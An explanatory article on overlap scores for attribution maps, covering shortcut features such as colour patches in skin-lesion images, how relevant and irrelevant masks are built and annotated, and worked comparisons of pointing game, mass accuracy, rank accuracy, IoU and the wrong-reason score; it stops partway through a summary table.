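# Overlap scores for attribution maps: measuring how much explanations highlight irrelevant features

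## What an overlap score compares

An attribution method assigns each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. These numbers form an attribution map, which for an image is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree. Overlap scores are one way to compare them. People mark the parts of an input that should, or should not, determine the prediction, and the score measures how closely a map agrees with the marks.

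Skin-cancer classifiers are a well-studied example. The public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) holds photographs of benign and malignant lesions, and many of the benign ones show a coloured patch, used for colour calibration, beside the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found patches in 46% of the 19,298 benign images they retrieved and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A network can therefore do well on this archive by detecting patches. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained a standard image network on the archive and computed heatmaps, which highlighted the patch.

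A doctor would want the heatmap to highlight the lesion. If it highlights a patch outside the lesion, the network may have learned to rely on the patch, in which case the map is correct. But the same heatmap could also appear if the network relies on the lesion and the attribution method highlights the wrong area.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found that an ordinarily trained classifier was right on 96.5% of benign images with a patch but only 55.9% of those without one. This gap suggests that the network itself relies on the patches. However, they also noticed that the images with patches show lesions at a smaller scale and may be easier to classify, so the gap is not conclusive.

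Nauta and colleagues showed that their network uses the patch by editing the images. They pasted patches into images of malignant lesions, discarded those where the patch overlapped the lesion, and ran the remaining 361 through the already trained network with and without the patch. The network's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it flags, fell from 0.886 without the patch to 0.191 with it. Filling the same spots with artificial skin caused no such drop, so the fall came from the patch itself rather than from covering part of the image. They closely followed the training procedure of Rieger and colleagues, whose heatmaps were therefore very probably right and whose model was at fault.

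The patch is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A researcher calculates an overlap score from only the attribution map and a mask, which is an array of ones and zeros that marks the pixels belonging to the patch. The calculation does not use the drop from 0.886 to 0.191.

### How the methods produce a map

Write $f(x)$ for the score that a model gives to one class on the input $x$, and $x_i$ for a single pixel or other feature. Gradient saliency is the size of the derivative of that score with respect to each feature:

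$$S_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A large value means that a tiny change in the pixel would move the score a lot. Some versions keep the sign. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced such maps for image classifiers. In the same year *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced occlusion, which covers part of the image and records how far the score falls:

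$$O_w(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus w})$$

Here $w$ is the window, the area that occlusion covers at each step, and $x_{\setminus w}$ is the image with that area replaced by a filler such as plain grey. Sliding the window across the image gives a value for each position, and the window's size affects the map.

Gradient saliency and occlusion can give opposite results for the same feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, illustrates this with a model that has a single input and the score $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x = 1$ the curve has flattened out, which is usually called saturation, and the derivative is only about 0.034, so gradient saliency marks the input as nearly irrelevant. Setting the input to zero, as occlusion would, lowers the score from 0.993 to 0.

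Comparisons regularly include six other methods. Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input, and multiplies each average by the change in that feature. SmoothGrad averages gradient saliency over many copies of the input with random noise added. Grad-CAM, which produced the heatmaps of the coloured patch, takes the grids of pattern detections in a late layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, sums them, and keeps the positive part. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant. LIME repeatedly hides random parts of the input, fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, and uses the model's coefficients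 as the map.

Even a single method can give different maps for the same prediction. For the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly if the baseline is (0, 0). It gives all the credit to $x_2$ if the baseline is (1, 0), because $x_1$ then never changes along the path. By the same reasoning, if a baseline image already contained the coloured patch, the patch would get no credit, regardless of how it affected the network's output.

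### Four cases

Whether the model uses the patch is one fact, and whether the map highlights it is another.

| | Map highlights the patch | Map leaves the patch dark |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the patch** | The map is right and exposes a faulty model | The map is wrong and a faulty model looks sound |
| **Model ignores the patch** | The map is wrong and a sound model looks faulty | The map is right and the model is sound |

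An overlap score depends on whether a map highlights the marked irrelevant region, but not on whether the network uses that region. Suppose a researcher ranks attribution methods by the wrong-reason score, the share of the marked region that a map highlights, and treats a low value as good. This ranking makes sense for a network that ignores patches. For the network that Nauta and colleagues tested, which used patches as a shortcut, it would put first the method that missed the shortcut most completely.

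The same patches can belong in either row. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) blended them step by step into melanoma images and measured the average change in a model's output per step. For a ResNet18, a common image network, the average change was 0.00531 when half the benign training images had patches and 0.00061 when none did, a ratio of about nine to one. The ratio was even higher in the three other architectures they tried. If an attribution method highlighted 80% of the patch for both versions of the ResNet18, its wrong-reason score would be 0.8 both times, even though the map would be right about the network trained with patches and badly misleading about the one trained without them.

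In practice, attribution maps sometimes miss features the model relies on and sometimes credit features it ignores. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) joined four measurements of iris flowers to the records in a breast-cancer dataset, so that either set of features could predict the label. Their network's average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network was relying on them. Yet LIME picked out only one important feature, which came from the cancer records. Sarpong and Commey note the opposite error in LRP. Under some LRP rules, a feature with no effect on the output still receives relevance.

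An overlap score can grade the attribution method only once someone has established whether the model depends on the feature. One way to do this is to edit the input, as with the pasted patches. Another is to plant a feature and check that the model depends on it. Ross and colleagues did this with Decoy MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that had reached 96% test accuracy on the ordinary digits reached 55% on these. A map for that network should highlight the square, and the maps from LIME and from input gradients both did.

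A network can use a feature to some degree, so not every case fits neatly into one row of the table. When Nauta and colleagues erased the patches from benign images, the share that the network correctly classified as benign fell from 0.999 to 0.788, so for most of those images the lesion and its surroundings were enough. A perfect map of such a network would put some weight on the patch and some elsewhere, but nobody knows the right proportions. They also retrained the network on images with every patch painted out, so that it never saw a patch beside a lesion. Pasting patches into malignant images still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. They suspect that the patches were too unlike anything in its training data. Whatever the reason, the pasted patches changed the network's output, so it would be hard to call a map wrong for highlighting them.

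Penzel and Denzler ran into a similar difficulty. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and two on sets where fur colour predicted whether the animal was a cat or a dog, and found it unclear how LIME's map for the ordinary network differed from the other two. This may reflect a real similarity between the networks rather than a failure of LIME. By Penzel and Denzler's own measure, the ordinary network responded to fur colour almost as strongly as the biased ones (0.0099 against 0.0109 and 0.0110), although only the biased networks changed their predictions.

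### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what people think should matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that the field kept confusing the two and that this confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. The skin-cancer equivalent is a heatmap that highlights the lesion when the network bases its prediction on the patch.

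They also proposed a rule that seems to forbid all overlap scores: "Faithfulness evaluation should not involve human-provided gold labels." Human labels reflect what people think the model should do, so agreement with them measures plausibility. Sarpong and Commey criticize tests that compare maps with boxes drawn around objects for the same reason. A map can match the box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

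The objection is right about a mask used alone. It is weaker once an experiment has shown that the model depends on the patch, because the annotator then only marks where the patch is. The only human opinion about what should matter that remains in the test is the choice of which feature to examine.

The distinction has not become easier to apply since 2020. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model. Researchers still commonly assume that a model used the regions a map highlights. *CAMEO* (2026), a framework for diagnosing skin conditions, defines these regions as "the evidence the model used" and repaints parts of the training images accordingly. It first screens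 the maps for stability, checking that an invisible change to the image leaves the highlighted region in place. This check is sensible, but a method that highlighted every ruler in every photograph, regardless of what the network did, could also pass it.

### Where the tests came from

Overlap tests grew out of using saliency maps to find objects. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used the maps as a starting point for cutting an object out of its background without training a separate model. If a map can locate an object, researchers can also check the map against the object's known location. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, describe the two usual forms of this test. In one, researchers keep the pixels above some threshold and measure how well they coincide with a box or outline around the object. In the other, called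 the pointing game, a map passes if its brightest pixel falls on the object.

Both tests assume that the model decides from the object alone. Nobody can guarantee this for real photographs, because the background often indicates the answer. Another weakness of the pointing game is that always pointing at the middle of the image scores well, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Arras and colleagues responded by building artificial scenes with a uniform background, so that the information needed for the answer lay on the objects.

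Marking what is irrelevant has a different origin, in training. Earlier work had asked annotators for rationales, the passages of a text that justify its label, and used them to train text classifiers. Ross and colleagues turned this around. They defined a matrix $A$ with a row for each training example and a column for each input dimension, where $A_{nd} = 1$ says that dimension $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$. During training they added a penalty for any gradient in the marked places:

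$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ on example $n$, and $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. They marked irrelevant features because the target gradient for those is known to be zero. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant feature ought to be, and it should often be small when the model is far from changing its prediction. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives the broader motive: people who teach a task usually explain their answers, whereas a model in training gets only questions and answers, which many rules can fit.

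The penalty and the wrong-reason score both compare a map with the marks, but they rest on opposite assumptions. Researchers who train with the penalty assume that the gradient describes the model accurately, so they change the model. When they use the score to grade attribution methods, they assume that the model's behaviour is known and treat a bad score as a fault in the map. Masks from the training work suit this second purpose better than one might expect because, as Heo and colleagues remark, a mask of irrelevant features is usually meant to counter a shortcut that a classifier is already known to exploit.

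## Marking the relevant and irrelevant regions

The masks that researchers use with the skin-cancer archive mark only the coloured patch. Outside the patch, they do not distinguish between the lesion, healthy skin and other things that mislead a classifier. Heo and colleagues, who trained networks with these masks, acknowledge that they do not cover every misleading cue in the images. An outline of the lesion marks the main evidence but may leave out other relevant areas, since a doctor may have good reason to look at the surrounding skin too.

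### Relevant, irrelevant and undecided

"Not marked relevant" and "marked irrelevant" are therefore different claims, and keeping them apart takes two masks. Let $R_i = 1$ where annotators say that pixel $i$ should help decide the answer, and $I_i = 1$ where they say it should not. If the two masks never overlap, what remains is

$$U_i = 1 - R_i - I_i$$

The pixels with $U_i = 1$ form an undecided area, about which nobody has made a claim.

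Suppose a map puts 50% of its attribution on the lesion, 40% on the surrounding skin and 10% on the patch. A researcher who has only the lesion outline will count 50% of the attribution as misplaced, while one who has only the patch mask will count 10%. They differ over the 40% on the skin, and neither can tell from their mask whether it is misplaced.

Context is the usual reason for leaving an area undecided. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) annotated photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet collection. They defined a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that tends to appear alongside it, such as fingers with a sticking plaster. Under this definition, water is spurious for a drake, but it does make a duck more likely, and a standard network relied on it. The network's accuracy on drakes fell by at least 41.5% when Singla and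 Feizi added noise to a spurious region, and by at most 4.6% when they added it to a core one. Marking the water irrelevant is reasonable if the classifier needs to recognise ducks on lawns, but less so if it will sort holiday photographs.

Annotators can outline a lesion without knowing anything about the classifier. But they can mark an irrelevant region only after someone suspects a particular shortcut, and the resulting mask covers only that shortcut. Marking irrelevant regions is often easier to automate, however, because the same patch or tag appears in many images.

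Marking irrelevant regions may also be more useful in training than marking relevant ones. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, used a dataset of clothing images with a small square added in one corner. They trained some networks to focus on the garment and others to ignore the square, then compared each network's Grad-CAM maps with the garment's outline. They used the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The score was 0.65 for the network trained to ignore the square, 0.44 for the one trained to focus on the garment, and 0.27 for one trained with neither kind of mark. All the marks were exact, and they warn that real annotators can't be that precise.

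### Boxes and outlines

A box is quicker to draw than an outline, but it includes background at the corners. A knife 100 pixels long and 10 wide, lying at 45 degrees, fills only about a sixth of the smallest upright box around it. A map that highlights the other five sixths gains credit if the box marks a relevant region and loses credit if it marks an irrelevant one, even though those pixels lie outside the knife.

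*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combines eight image datasets with masks of both kinds. Security X-rays have boxes around prohibited items, and the other seven datasets have pixel outlines. For three of those seven (pets, actions and everyday objects), the outline is the foreground, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a stand-in for what a person would mark, although no annotator said that the whole animal mattered. When people choose what to mark, they tend to pick out parts. For example, the annotators in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) favoured the faces of living things.

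Mohseni and colleagues also scored Grad-CAM maps for 100 pictures of cats and dogs against both the full outline and the areas that people had selected. The two sets of scores correlated strongly (0.896), but the scores from selected areas agreed better with other people's ratings of how good the maps were (a correlation of 0.428, compared with 0.268 for the scores from outlines). So selected areas come closer to what people want from an explanation, though this result concerns only plausibility, not faithfulness.

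### Masks from the program that made the image

Experimenters who plant a feature know where it is. In the clothing images that Hagos and colleagues used, the planted square measures 4 by 4 pixels in a 28 by 28 image, so the mask covers 2% of the input. Decoy-MNIST works the same way, with a grey square in one corner of each handwritten digit image. Heo and colleagues use the name Decoy-MNIST for a different dataset, in which the digit fills one half of the image and a colour that reveals the label fills the other, so their mask covers 50%. Two papers can therefore report results on "Decoy-MNIST" with irrelevant regions of very different sizes.

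Even an exact mask can leave out information. In an existing version of the clothing images, the square is in a random corner. Hagos and colleagues adapted this into a new version in which the square is in the same corner for every image of a class. An empty corner is then informative too, because it rules out the classes whose square belongs there, but the mask marks only the square.

Arras and colleagues extended the same approach with CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about 10,000 rendered scenes. Each scene holds 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders at random positions on the same uninformative grey surface. To get the outlines, they rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and each object in a different colour.

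Each of the 39,761 simple questions asks about one object, for example "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" One mask marks that object. A second mask marks every object in the scene and is used for a weaker check of whether a map at least avoids the empty background.

The 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparison and spatial relations, and for these it is much less clear what is relevant. Each question comes from a small program of 2 to 24 steps. One example selects the shiny things, keeps the spheres, confirms that exactly one is left, and looks for anything else of the same size. The steps pass sets of objects to one another, and Arras and colleagues built nested masks from those sets:

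| Mask | Rule | Objects marked in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Objects that the program had to single out | The small brown sphere |
| Unique First-non-empty | The above, plus the last non-empty set that the program produced | Also the three other small objects |
| Union | Every set that any step produced, apart from the full scene at the start | Also a large purple cylinder, which is shiny |
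| All Objects | Everything except the background | The whole scene |

None of these masks is the correct one. A network that counts red cubes also has to process the blue ones, at least enough to rule them out, so a map that highlights a blue cube could be accurate. About a tenth of the complex questions have no Unique mask, because their programs never single out an object.

### Masks from a network

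Singla and Feizi relied mainly on a network to outline features, because doing it by hand in tens of thousands of photographs would have cost too much. They chose a network trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, because the units near its output often respond to things that people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they took the five units that contributed most to the class score. Crowdworkers saw the five images that activated a unit most strongly, with heatmaps of where it responded, and judged whether it was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each unit and the majority decided, which gave 1,000 core features and 160 spurious ones. Each unit's activation maps then served as masks for 65 images of its class. The dataset has 52,521 images.

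In a second group of judgements, workers assessed whether each unit responded to the same thing across its 65 images. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that it did. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes, where workers confirmed 96.5% of the core features but 86.8% of the spurious ones. The masks of irrelevant regions are therefore less reliable than the masks of relevant regions.

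The masks are heatmaps from a network, not regions drawn by people. Singla and Feizi point out that a mask overlaps with its feature but may not cover it completely. This was acceptable for their purpose of adding noise to a region and measuring the effect on accuracy. It is more of a problem when grading attribution maps, because the maps are then compared with another heatmap. Grad-CAM also builds its maps from a late layer, and it could score well merely because its blobs have a similar shape. The undecided area is also large, because the workers judged only five of the network's 2,048 units for each class.

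### Masks from several annotators

Mohseni and colleagues asked ten crowdworkers to annotate each of 1,100 images and 400 texts. On images, the workers drew around the "salient area(s) that explain the target". Merging the drawings gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, with $m_i^{(a)} = 1$ if annotator $a$ marked pixel $i$ and $A$ annotators in all, the value is

$$\bar{m}_i = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} m_i^{(a)}$$

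Averaging the annotators' outlines keeps some of the disagreement that a single outline would hide, but it does not show why they disagreed. A value of 0.5 on a dog's body could mean that every annotator found it borderline and half included it, or that five people took the task to be about the whole dog and five about its face. The value also does not mean that the body is half as important as a region with a value of 1.

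Mohseni and colleagues then removed any marked area outside the object's exact outline, to correct for imprecise drawing. This also removed any context that an annotator marked on purpose, so the masks cannot show whether people regard water as evidence of a duck.

Many scores need a mask of ones and zeros, so when several people outline the same object, someone has to choose a rule for merging their outlines. For lung nodules, Saliency-Bench uses outlines from up to four radiologists and keeps the area that at least half of them marked. If four outlines sit one inside the next, with areas of 100, 120, 140 and 160 pixels, this rule gives a mask of 140 pixels. Requiring all four radiologists to agree would give 100 pixels, and accepting any radiologist's mark would give 160.

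Eye tracking is another way to collect masks. *HSI* describes a benchmark that combines eye tracking with a crowdsourcing experiment, because hand-labelled features are subjective. Gaze is harder to fake than a hand-drawn outline, but people look at many things they would not give as a reason.

### Rationales in text

For text, annotators mark words or sentences. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven such datasets and distinguishes sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence to justify the answer, from comprehensive rationales, which contain all the evidence.

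In the film reviews, the original rationales covered 7.45% of the validation text, but when new annotators marked everything relevant in a smaller set of reviews, they covered 19.10%. For articles on medical trials, the share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. If the documents are comparable, the original annotators left more than half of the evidence unmarked, and a map that correctly highlights that evidence would score lower.

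Instructions to annotators can also exclude evidence. One of the seven, e-SNLI, adds rationales to pairs of sentences already labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs labeled "neither", annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes how annotators for CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions, justified the correct answer. When a model picks a wrong answer, its attribution map is therefore compared with a mask that marks evidence for a different answer.

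Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, arguing that existing tests neglect contrastive questions and the level of detail the user wants. The same photograph could need one mask for "why a dog?" and a much smaller one for "why a husky and not a malamute?"

### How far annotators agree

Raw agreement is misleading when most of the input is unmarked. Two people who each mark 10% of the words at random will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both left the same words blank. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

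$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The two random annotators get a kappa of 0. If half of the words each one marked matched the other's, they would agree on 90% of all words, and kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

DeYoung and colleagues report these averages:

| Dataset | Task | Kappa | Comparison | Documents |
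|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Checking claims | 0.854 | Research team against existing marks | 24 |
| e-SNLI | Sentence pairs | 0.743 | Each of 3 annotators against the majority | 9,807 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 0.728 | Research team against existing marks | 99 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 0.712 | Each of 2 annotators against the majority | 96 |
| CoS-E | Multiple choice | 0.619 | Research team against existing marks | 100 |
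| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 0.618 | Each of 3 annotators against the majority | 199 |

They call the agreement substantial or better, but half of the rows somewhat overstate it because each annotator's own marks count towards the majority. In the film reviews, about 31% of the words that an annotator marked were not in the majority's rationale. The medical articles have no agreement figure because a single medical professional marked each one, which took about half an hour and cost about $13 per document.

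### Biases in people's feedback

Some researchers show people a finished map and ask them to rate or correct it, which takes less work than drawing a mask from scratch. The 200 crowdworkers who rated maps for Mohseni and colleagues penalised a map more for missing part of the animal than for highlighting the background. This bias is a problem when looking for shortcuts, because a highlighted background is often a sign of one. The raters were also lenient, giving no map less than 3 out of 10, although several maps scored below 0.3 against both kinds of mask. They judged LIME's blocky maps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones in ways that overlap with the masks did not explain.

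*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 713 people, on how users correct explanations. Each participant saw blurred photographs of faces, with a box that supposedly showed what a classifier had used, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. Earlier work had raised the concern that people's feedback depends on whether they see a model's mistakes early or late, but the order made little difference in these experiments. In the first experiment, when the box was wrong, participants covered 70% of the true face area if the mistakes came mostly late and 67% if they were evenly spread.

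Image difficulty mattered far more. Participants covered 88% of the face in easy images and 62% in hard ones. They also did better when the displayed box was right (80%) than when it was wrong (69%). Wrong boxes may have drawn participants towards them, but the gap could also arise because confirming a correct box takes one click and automatically gives a perfect score. The possible bias is still a reason to collect masks before annotators see any map, particularly for images in which the feature is hard to find.

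### What to record about a mask

Anyone who publishes or reuses masks should write down at least the following:

- The area of the mask as a share of each input, along with the share that is undecided. Later comparisons of methods depend on it.
- Who or what drew it. For people, this means how many worked on each item, their expertise and how the researchers recruited them. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* could not establish whether FEVER's annotators came from a crowdsourcing platform.
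- The instruction, word for word, including whether annotators had to mark all the evidence or only enough of it, whether they could mark context, and whether they had already seen a model's map.
- The agreement reached, with the statistic, the number of items and who was compared with whom. The individual masks are worth keeping too, so that others can try a different rule for merging them.
- The form of the mask (box, outline or graded values) and any later clipping, smoothing or resizing.

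## The overlap scores and how they are calculated

An overlap score reduces an attribution map and a mask to one number. There are many ways to do this, and they can disagree about which of two maps is better, even for a very small image. Take an image of 6 by 6 pixels in which an object covers 9 pixels and a coloured patch covers 4. The object is the relevant region, the patch is the irrelevant region, and the other 23 pixels are undecided. Two attribution methods produce these maps:

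| | 9 object pixels | 4 patch pixels | 23 other pixels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Map A** | 0.5 on each | 1.0 on one, 0 on three | 0 | 5.5 |
| **Map B** | 1.0 on one, 0.3 on eight | 0.2 on each | 0.1 on each | 6.5 |

Map A covers the object evenly, but its brightest pixel is on the patch. Map B peaks on the object and has faint attribution over the rest of the image, slightly stronger on the patch.

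The attribution of pixel $i$ is $a_i$, and the relevant and irrelevant masks are $R_i$ and $I_i$, as before. The relevant region has $K = \sum_i R_i$ pixels, which is 9 here. The formulas assume one non-negative value per pixel. Many methods give signed values for each colour channel, so researchers must first combine them.

Some scores also use a thresholded map, with $h_i = 1$ where $a_i > t$ and $h_i = 0$ elsewhere. In this example, the threshold $t$ is each map's mean, which is 0.153 for A and 0.181 for B. Map A then highlights 10 pixels, covering the whole object and one pixel of the patch. Map B highlights 13 pixels, covering the whole object and the whole patch.

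### Scores for the relevant region

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the pointing game, counts a hit for each map whose highest-valued pixel lies on the object:

$$\text{Pointing accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The final score averages this accuracy over the object categories. A single image gives only 0 or 1, and here B hits and A misses. The original test also widened each object by 15 pixels, because one of the methods produced maps only 7 pixels across on their shorter side and could not point precisely.

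If the bright patch pixel in A dropped from 1.0 to 0.4, A would score a hit, even though its other 35 values had stayed the same. Ties are also a problem. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives attribution methods from game theory, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies on the object. KernelSHAP got the top score, 0.961, in the paper's test of a vision transformer. This method divides the image into superpixels, small areas of similar colour, and gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value. With 80 superpixels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each has about 630 pixels on average, and only one pixel in the highest-valued superpixel has to lie on the object. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from the tied area, KernelSHAP fell below a method that had originally scored 0.855.

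One response is to test more pixels. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) keeps the brightest pixels that together hold a chosen share of the total attribution, and reports what fraction of them lie inside the object's box. The choice of share can change which map scores higher. A scores 0 and B scores 1 if only the brightest pixel counts, but A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.25 if every positive pixel counts. The paper's own method scored highest only when the maps kept at least 67% of their attribution.

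Mass accuracy uses every pixel and needs no threshold. It is the share of the total attribution that falls on the object:

$$\text{Mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i R_i\,a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Map A scores 4.5/5.5, or 0.82, and map B scores 3.4/6.5, or 0.52. The formula is also called attribution localisation or the energy-based pointing game. A map can score 1.00 without covering the whole object, since all its attribution could be on a single object pixel. The formula is undefined for a blank map. *Playing the Network Backward* adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that a blank map scores 0.

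Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the pixels. If $T_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-valued pixels, then

$$\text{Rank accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in T_K} R_i$$

It also runs from 0 to 1. The top nine pixels of A are the patch pixel and eight object pixels, so A scores 8/9, or 0.89. The top nine pixels of B are the object, so B scores 1.00. Arras and colleagues, who proposed this score, define it for pixels in strict order, but very sparse maps have many tied pixels. If a map is zero everywhere except at one object pixel, the other eight places in the top nine go to pixels tied at zero, and the map's score can be anything from 0.11 to 1.00 depending on how the software breaks ties.

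*Playing the Network Backward* uses a variant that always takes the top 1,000 pixels, or 2% of the image. A map can therefore get a perfect score while highlighting only part of an object larger than 1,000 pixels, but no map can get a perfect score if the object is smaller than that.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the thresholded map with the mask:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_i h_i R_i}{\sum_i h_i + \sum_i R_i - \sum_i h_i R_i}$$

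The denominator of IoU counts the pixels that lie in the highlighted area, the mask or both. Map A scores 9/10, or 0.90, and B scores 9/13, or 0.69. A score of 1 requires the highlighted area to match the object exactly. Arras and colleagues criticise this requirement because a classifier may rely on only part of an object. If a network recognises an object from three of its nine pixels, a map that highlights exactly those three has an IoU of 0.33 and a mass accuracy of 1.00.

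The threshold matters so much that two versions of IoU can rank the same maps in opposite orders. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, highlight exactly as many points as the mask contains, so that the size of the highlighted area cannot affect the result. If $m$ of the top $K$ pixels lie on the object, the rank accuracy is $q = m/K$ and the union contains $2K - m$ pixels. This gives

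$$\text{IoU}_{\text{top-}K} = \frac{m}{2K - m} = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

So for a single image, this version of IoU always ranks maps in the same order as rank accuracy. It scores A at 0.80 and B at 1.00, whereas thresholding at the mean put A ahead. An IoU score is hard to interpret unless the researchers also state how they chose the highlighted pixels.

The last score for the relevant region is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the map and the mask across all $N$ pixels:

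$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(R_i - \bar{R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{R}$ are the averages of the map and the mask. It runs from −1 to 1, and is undefined if the map has the same value everywhere. Map A scores 0.77 and B scores 0.71. Correlation needs no threshold, and it also works with graded masks, such as those made by averaging several annotators' outlines. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves it unchanged, which is not true of mass accuracy.

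### Scores for the irrelevant region

None of these scores uses the mask of the patch, so they would all stay the same if the bright pixel in A moved from the patch to an empty corner of the image. Measuring how much a map highlights a known shortcut therefore requires a score based on $I$.

The simplest is the share of attribution inside the irrelevant region, which is mass accuracy with the other mask:

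$$\text{Irrelevant share} = \frac{\sum_i I_i\,a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and map B looks slightly better on it, with 0.8/6.5, or 0.12, against 1.0/5.5, or 0.18, for map A. Every pixel is relevant, irrelevant or undecided, so the three shares add up to 1. The undecided share is 0 for A and about 0.35 for B.

A map's irrelevant share can fall even if the attribution on the patch stays the same. For example, if the attribution on each of the 23 undecided pixels in B doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, B's irrelevant share would fall from 0.12 to 0.09. Reporting the undecided share as well helps readers see where the rest of the attribution went.

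Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, proposed the wrong-reason score as a quantitative complement to checking heatmaps by eye. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Set negative attributions to zero and scale the rest to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each value with 1 if it exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, and with 0 otherwise.
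3. Count the ones that fall inside the irrelevant region.
4. Divide by the area of that region.

If $b_i$ is the result of the second step for pixel $i$, then

$$\text{Wrong-reason score} = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,I_i}{\sum_i I_i}$$

A score of 0 means the map highlights none of the patch, and 1 means it highlights all of it. With the thresholds used here, A scores 1/4, or 0.25, and B scores 4/4, or 1.00.

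Friedrich and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to the average pixel value over all the maps in the test set, whereas the example uses each map's own mean. With a shared threshold, a map's score depends partly on the other maps, so the same map can score lower if the others have higher average values after scaling.

Dividing by the mask's area puts large and small patches on the same scale, but the score does not depend on what the map highlights outside the patch. A map that highlights the entire image scores 1, the same as a map that highlights only the patch, although only the second would show an investigator that the patch is special. The score also does not depend on how bright the map is above the threshold, and with a very small mask it changes in large steps. For the 4-pixel patch, it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

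Friedrich and colleagues caution that a low score does not show that a model's reasons are right, because the model may rely on another shortcut that nobody has marked. They take a score of 1 as a sign that the model relies on the patch, which assumes that the map is accurate. For the same ordinarily trained networks on Decoy-MNIST, the average score was 23% with input gradients, 39% with Grad-CAM and 60% with LIME, so the score depends heavily on the attribution method.

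### Why the two maps split the scores

| Score | Better when | Map A | Map B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Higher | 0 | 1 | B |
| Mass accuracy | Higher | 0.82 | 0.52 | A |
| Rank accuracy | Higher | 0.89 | 1.00 | B |
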